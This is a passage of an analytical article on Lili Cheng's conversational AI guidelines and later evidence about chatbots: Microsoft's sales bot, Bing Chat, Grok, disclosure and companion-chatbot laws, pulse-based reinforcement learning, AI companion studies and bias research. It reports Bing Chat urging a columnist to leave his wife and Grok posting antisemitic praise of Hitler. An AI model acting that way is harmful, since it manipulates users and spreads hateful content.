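Microsoft's best evidence that anyone used the guidelines is an account of its own marketing team, published a year later in *Building responsible and trustworthy conversational AI*. The team built an assistant that e-mailed potential customers to find out whether they were interested in Microsoft's products. Before building it, the team wrote a document describing the assistant's tasks, technical requirements, expected benefits and business goals. This helped the team find unusual cases in advance and avoid building unnecessary features.

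The team then identified two situations that called for a person. The assistant flagged a conversation if it could not work out what the customer wanted, perhaps because the reply was long or complicated. An employee could then answer or tell the assistant what to do next, and could use phrases from the exchange to train it. The assistant also flagged requests outside its program, such as one from a student who wanted information but did not intend to buy anything. The team monitored how accurately the assistant recognized customers' intentions and how often customers abandoned the conversation, including after each change.

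This is a believable example of Cheng's method, but Microsoft used it to illustrate only the three of the ten guidelines that most directly help a sales team: purpose, transfer to a person and reliability. The company published no error rates and no comparison with a bot built without the guidelines. An employee could also reply "through the assistant", so a customer might not know whether a person or a program had written an e-mail. In her announcement, Cheng had specifically asked developers to make such mixed arrangements clear, but the account does not cover how the team did so.

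Microsoft did have binding terms for outside developers. Its code of conduct for the Bot Framework required a privacy policy, a welcome message and a way for users to report abuse. If employees also took part in the conversation, the developer had to tell users beforehand. Microsoft could remove content or cut off a bot that broke these rules, but it accepted no obligation to do so.

The code covered much less than the guidelines. It did not require a bot to be reliable or to transfer users to a person. Its ban on abusive bots applied to those built "with the following intent", so it would not have covered a developer who carelessly released another Tay without intending to harass anyone. The guidelines did address carelessness, but they carried no penalties. The code's penalties were aimed chiefly at malice and missing notices.

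### Bing Chat and Grok

Later chatbots were far more capable than the ones Cheng had in mind, but their makers ran into some of the same problems. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot built into its search engine, to a limited group of testers. Within days it told Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

Microsoft's Bing team responded in a blog post on 15 February that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the bot or provoke it into replies outside its intended tone, and that the bot sometimes mirrored the tone of the questions. The team had not fully foreseen that people would use a search tool for social entertainment. Two days later Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, but it soon began to relax the limit.

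Cheng's first guideline applies directly, since Microsoft had defined a purpose for the bot without anticipating how people would use it. Her 2016 advice to start with a smaller release also holds up fairly well. The limited test exposed the problem before Microsoft opened the service to everyone, although the company was still publicly embarrassed.

Grok's failure was more similar to Tay's. On 8 July 2025 the chatbot, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic remarks on X, formerly Twitter. Four days later, xAI apologized and blamed a code change that had been active for 16 hours, about as long as Tay's first run. The change gave Grok outdated instructions to reply like a human, reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not worry about offending people who were "politically correct". xAI said these instructions led Grok to echo extremist views in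 users' posts.

Tay repeated users' words, Bing Chat picked up their tone, and Grok had instructions to match it. Cheng's advice to plan for abuse from the start is relevant to all three. Restricting Grok to a narrow subject, like a pizza bot, would not have been practical because people use it to discuss the news. Checking its replies would have been practical, and praise for Hitler is among the easier things to catch. Traceability helped xAI find the faulty instructions, but only after the posts had appeared.

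### Disclosure becomes a legal duty

One of the ten guidelines is now law in some places. California acted before Cheng's announcement, with a law signed in September 2018 and in force from July 2019. It prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. A clear disclosure protects the bot's operator. The law does not require every bot to identify itself, so a pizza bot that gave no notice but had no deceptive purpose would probably not break it.

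The European Union's AI Act goes further. Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. Certain systems that the law authorizes for detecting or investigating crime are exempt. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing other parts of the Act, including a separate duty to mark AI-generated content for systems already on the market, but not the chatbot notice. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small businesses.

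Cheng wanted users to know a bot's limitations and that it could be wrong, but the European duty in this part of Article 50 requires only that they know it is AI. The duty would now apply to a bot like Xiaoice, which dodged a user's question about whether it was human. It would have made little difference to Tay, Bing Chat or Grok, because their makers openly presented them as AI.

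## Emotional intelligence, bias and diverse teams, 2018 to 2026

Some months before the guidelines, Cheng made a more hopeful case for AI in *Why You Shouldn’t Be Afraid of Artificial Intelligence*, an article in TIME magazine. The article probably dates from January 2018, because it carries the label "Optimist" and Bill Gates edited an issue on optimism that Global Citizen described as TIME's first of the year. Axios' *Bill Gates* (2018) covered that issue on 7 January.

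### Technology that adapts to people

Cheng wrote that people had always had to adapt to technology by learning commands, keypads and search terms, and that AI would reverse this. She imagined a personal guide, tailored to its user's habits, that could help with scheduling, managing a team or even being a better parent.

Such a guide would have to cope with the way people talk. Cheng drew on the psychologist Steven Pinker's book *The Stuff of Thought* for the idea that language combines logical rules with unpredictable passion. On a date or in a business negotiation, people are often vague on purpose because it lets them take a social risk. She concluded that AI should recognize when people do better on their own, and "when not to record, when not to interrupt or distract".

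This rule is useful because it requires designers to plan for the system doing nothing. But Cheng did not explain how a system would recognize such moments, and her two aims conflict. A guide learns a person's habits by recording them, and software that must decide whether a conversation is too private to record has to be listening already. Letting the user switch it off would be simpler, but then the person is adapting to the technology again.

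### What a pulse signal taught a simulated car

In August 2019, Cheng discussed emotion more directly in an interview with The Seattle Times, including the signals that reveal it and the need for people to know what is real. She cited an experiment by Microsoft researchers Daniel McDuff and Ashish Kapoor. The newspaper attributed a line about aligning machines with "the values of humanity" to their paper, but the line comes from their April 2019 Microsoft Research blog post, *Toward Emotionally Intelligent Artificial Intelligence*.

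The post lists four abilities an emotionally intelligent machine would need: recognizing people's emotions, responding to them, expressing emotion, and using emotion in its own decisions. The experiment concerned only the last.

In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) addressed a problem in reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. A simulated car that is penalized only for crashing must crash many times before it learns to avoid walls. A human driver becomes nervous before the crash, and the pulse in the fingers weakens as the body diverts blood to the muscles and vital organs. McDuff and Kapoor wanted to give the car a similar early warning.

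Two men and two women, all with at least seven years' driving experience, each drove through a virtual maze for about 20 minutes with a pulse sensor on one finger. The researchers scaled the strength of the pulse from 0 to 1, with low values indicating stress, and trained a neural network to predict it from the driver's view of the maze. On later stretches of the same drives, the network's typical error was between 0.10 and 0.19. The error for random guesses was 0.21 higher on average. After training, the network could estimate from any view how tense a person would be there, without a driver.

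The car then learned to steer by itself, using a combined reward:

reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse strength

The car's task was to maintain speed, travel far from the starting point or reach a goal, with a large penalty for crashing. The weight λ (lambda) set the balance between the task and the predicted pulse, from 0 (pulse only) to 1 (task only).

Middle values such as 0.25, which put three quarters of the weight on the pulse, worked best over ten training runs. The car learned its tasks faster than with either reward alone and began avoiding collisions sooner. When the pulse counted for too much, the car stayed safe by hardly moving. In another test, the researchers started with the pulse reward alone and reduced its share to less than 2% by the 95th attempt. That car went longer without crashing than one with the value fixed at 0.25. The paper graphs these gains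 but gives no percentage for collisions avoided.

McDuff and Kapoor tested whether the network had only learned to measure the distance to the nearest wall. They trained a car with a reward based on the exact distance, and the car trained with the pulse-based reward did better. A weakness is that the driving results came from the network trained on one man, whose pulse it predicted least accurately of the four. They report similar results with the other networks.

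The experiment supports only the claim that a prediction of human stress can be a useful training signal for a car in a maze. It did not test whether a machine can understand a person, since the car had no passenger whose feelings it could notice. A weak pulse may mean that someone is startled, afraid or anxious, and a chatbot would have to tell these apart and work out the cause. When a reporter told Zo that she was bullied for being Muslim, her words contained what the bot needed to know, and a pulse reading would have added little.

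McDuff and Kapoor wrote in the paper that they were not trying to model biological processes. They were less restrained in their blog post, where they looked forward to machines that "mimic the ability to feel". They also acknowledged much debate about whether people's faces and bodily signals reflect what they feel, which is a serious problem for any system that relies on such signals.

The same post describes a speech generator with a separate control for the emotion in the voice. Such a voice can sound sympathetic whether or not the software has understood anything, which is a good reason for Cheng to insist that people know what is real.

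### AI companions and loneliness

In 2018, Cheng presented a goal broader than safer driving, which Micron summarized as making computers intelligent, empathetic and truly interactive. In her guidelines that year she was more cautious, advising developers to consider involving people when a conversation called for empathy.

Many people have since turned to AI for company. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), 27% of American adult internet users had significant emotional or social involvement with AI. A Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, reported by Gault (2026) in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, found that a third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong friendship in person, so most of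 those who used AI as a companion must have had one too.

Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers warned that they could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI, AI changes people's social lives, or something else explains both. Young people with no friendships of any kind were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026), a local news report on what appears to be the same study, reported that safety at home, household finances and supportive relationships were more strongly linked to well-being than online habits.

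Almost half of the Australians with an AI friend rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. In most countries, a medium rating was the most common. These answers suggest that some young people get something they value from an AI companion, but do not show that the companion understands them.

Following the same people over time can give a better idea of what comes first. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. The researchers measured how much the chatbot had become part of each person's daily life, how much they used it for companionship, and how much they confided in it.

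People who used the chatbot intensively at the start tended to continue, and they later confided in it more. Heavier use at the start had no direct link to well-being a year later, but sustained use was linked to it, mainly because heavier users spent less time with other people in person. The effect through in-person time was small, at about 0.02 standard deviations of well-being for each standard deviation of use, which is roughly the gap between an average user and a fairly heavy one.

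Even this study does not establish the cause. Zhang and colleagues accounted for well-being at the start but measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being in the same follow-up survey. Someone who lost touch with friends during the year might have turned to the chatbot afterward. Nearly two thirds of the original participants were also missing from the follow-up. The team cites other studies in which companions reduced loneliness or helped people feel heard, so Cheng's hope has some support.

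The best causal evidence comes from a randomized experiment, but it concerns general assistants. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States. They assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 for one day, and blocked more than thirty such services. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations the team collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

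Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group. Its members also had more in-person contact and felt better supported, while their working time did not change significantly. Among the 442 people who answered a final survey two weeks after the ban ended, those in the two-week group were still less lonely. The break made no significant difference to participants' mood or wider psychological well-being.

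Participants were randomly assigned to give up AI for different lengths of time, so the difference in loneliness is unlikely to reflect the kind of people who use it. But they knew which group they were in, and all had agreed to give up AI in exchange for $40 a week, so people who depend heavily on it may not have signed up. The experiment is also weak evidence about companion chatbots that lonely people choose for comfort. Taking a chatbot away from someone who has nobody else to talk to could have the opposite effect.

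The results suggest an application of Cheng's TIME article that she did not mention. Some participants said that without AI they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. An assistant that answers a question well may remove a reason to talk to someone, even if it never pretends to be a friend. Knowing "when not to help" could include suggesting that the user ask a colleague. However, a company that profits from frequent use has little incentive to build an assistant that does this.

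### Laws on companions and emotion recognition

Some American states now regulate companion chatbots. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. It exempts bots used only for customer service. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not a person and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

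New York's law took effect in November 2025. It also requires a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and regular reminders to users of any age that they are not talking to a human.

These laws are consistent with Cheng's view that people should know what is real, and their crisis procedures address the most urgent danger. The laws do less to keep chatbots from replacing time with other people. A person can know that a companion is software and still talk to it instead of calling a friend. A reminder after three hours will not reach someone who does this for half an hour every evening. Xiaoice's designers set a stricter limit by ending sessions after 30 minutes.

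Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has also restricted the kind of reading of emotional signals that interested Cheng. It bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover software that guesses mood from the meaning of typed words, so most text chatbots fall outside it.

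### Biased data and diverse teams

Four drivers were enough to test an idea in a maze, but would be a poor basis for a product meant to read everyone's emotions. Cheng's argument about bias starts with this kind of problem. She wanted data that represent the people a system will serve, tools that people without a doctorate can use, and writers and designers on the teams that build conversational systems.

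In an undated statement for AI4ALL, an organization that helps people from underrepresented groups enter AI, Cheng called diversity and inclusion crucial for avoiding harms such as algorithmic bias. She advises the organization, and Microsoft supports it.

Women of IxD cites Cheng's chatbot Tay as evidence that AI data can be biased even when a woman of color leads the design. On the Dot, a newsletter about women's careers, wrote that Cheng and her team had worked on Tay for months, and that she afterward thought social norms might be harder to build than the technology.

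The objection shows that a diverse leader is not enough to prevent bias. It is weaker against Cheng's claim, which is about teams rather than a single manager, because the makeup of the groups that built Tay is not public. Tay also failed partly because nobody blocked the "repeat after me" game. Someone who had been harassed online, whatever their sex or race, might have spotted that danger quickly.

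Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested the link between programmers and bias. They asked each of about 400 machine-learning engineers, mostly students at a university bootcamp and the rest freelancers, to write a program that predicted people's math scores from the personal details on a job application. The engineers then applied their programs to 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew.

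The team randomly divided the engineers into four groups:

- One received training data from an unrepresentative sample of people, as often happens in practice.
- Another received data without that flaw.
- A third received the flawed data with a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The last received the flawed data, the reminder and a short paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

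The researchers also changed only the sex on some applications to see whether a program's prediction changed.

Flawed data caused most of the bias. Better data helped partly by making the programs more accurate, but a third of the benefit came from engineers working harder when they had good data. The team found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of unconscious bias wrote less biased programs.

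Diversity also helped because two men's programs were more likely to make the same mistakes, which averaging did not remove. A man's and a woman's programs were equally accurate on average but erred on different people, so averaging their predictions canceled some of the errors. A mixed team can therefore do better even if none of its members is less biased than the others.

These results strongly support Cheng's first proposal, representative data, and provide a better argument for diverse teams than the usual one. They are also relevant to her wish for simpler tools. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most did not follow its advice, and their programs turned out worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder. Building the correction into a tool would probably help more people than explaining it in a document. The same may be true of Microsoft's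 ten guidelines.

But the experiment leaves much of her case untested. The engineers worked alone, and the researchers formed "teams" by averaging their predictions. Nobody could object in a meeting, which is how a writer or designer would most likely stop a bad launch. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, so the study provides little evidence about those groups. Cowgill and colleagues caution that many results may be specific to their setting.

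Chatbots also complicate the advice about data. A math score gives a program a correct answer to aim for, and a representative sample brings it closer, but a conversation has no such answer. A representative sample of what people write on Twitter would contain plenty of racism, and a bot that learned it accurately would still be a bad bot. Cheng's advice works well for making sure that a system understands different dialects, but someone has to choose which examples its replies should follow, as Xiaoice's designers did when they left out people who swore or bullied. Writers and designers can contribute most by helping to make those choices.

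### Her remarks since 2020

Few public remarks by Cheng are available from her years at Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI assistants, and none on these subjects are available from her current post. According to her Microsoft biography from the Copilot years, she continued to advise AI4ALL and promoted diverse talent in AI.

Cheng's fullest statement from that period is *An Interview with Lili Cheng*, an undated conversation with the consulting firm RGP. She said AI would give companies more options, and that they would need human judgment to choose among them and think through the consequences. This extends her idea of a person in the loop, because the person now decides even when the system has worked well.

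She also dismissed the view that AI destroys jobs, which she attributed largely to poorly informed people and fear of change. She said that librarians had survived the internet and accountants had survived accounting software. She claimed that AI has more power to create jobs than to eliminate them, but she gave no figures, and her examples show only that some occupations adapt. She called for affordable training at every stage of working life. The interview did not cover emotion or bias.

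Cordova (2024), in *AI Industry Accelerators*, quotes Cheng as saying that "AI needs to be built in a way that earns trust", but names no occasion or source. The longer version of the quotation lists fairness, reliability and safety, transparency, accountability, privacy and inclusion, which are Microsoft's corporate principles for AI. Cordova also dates Cheng's arrival at Microsoft to 2006, eleven years too late. The quotation may be genuine, but it is safer to rely on Cheng's 2018 announcement of the guidelines, where she wrote that "earning that trust begins with transparency".
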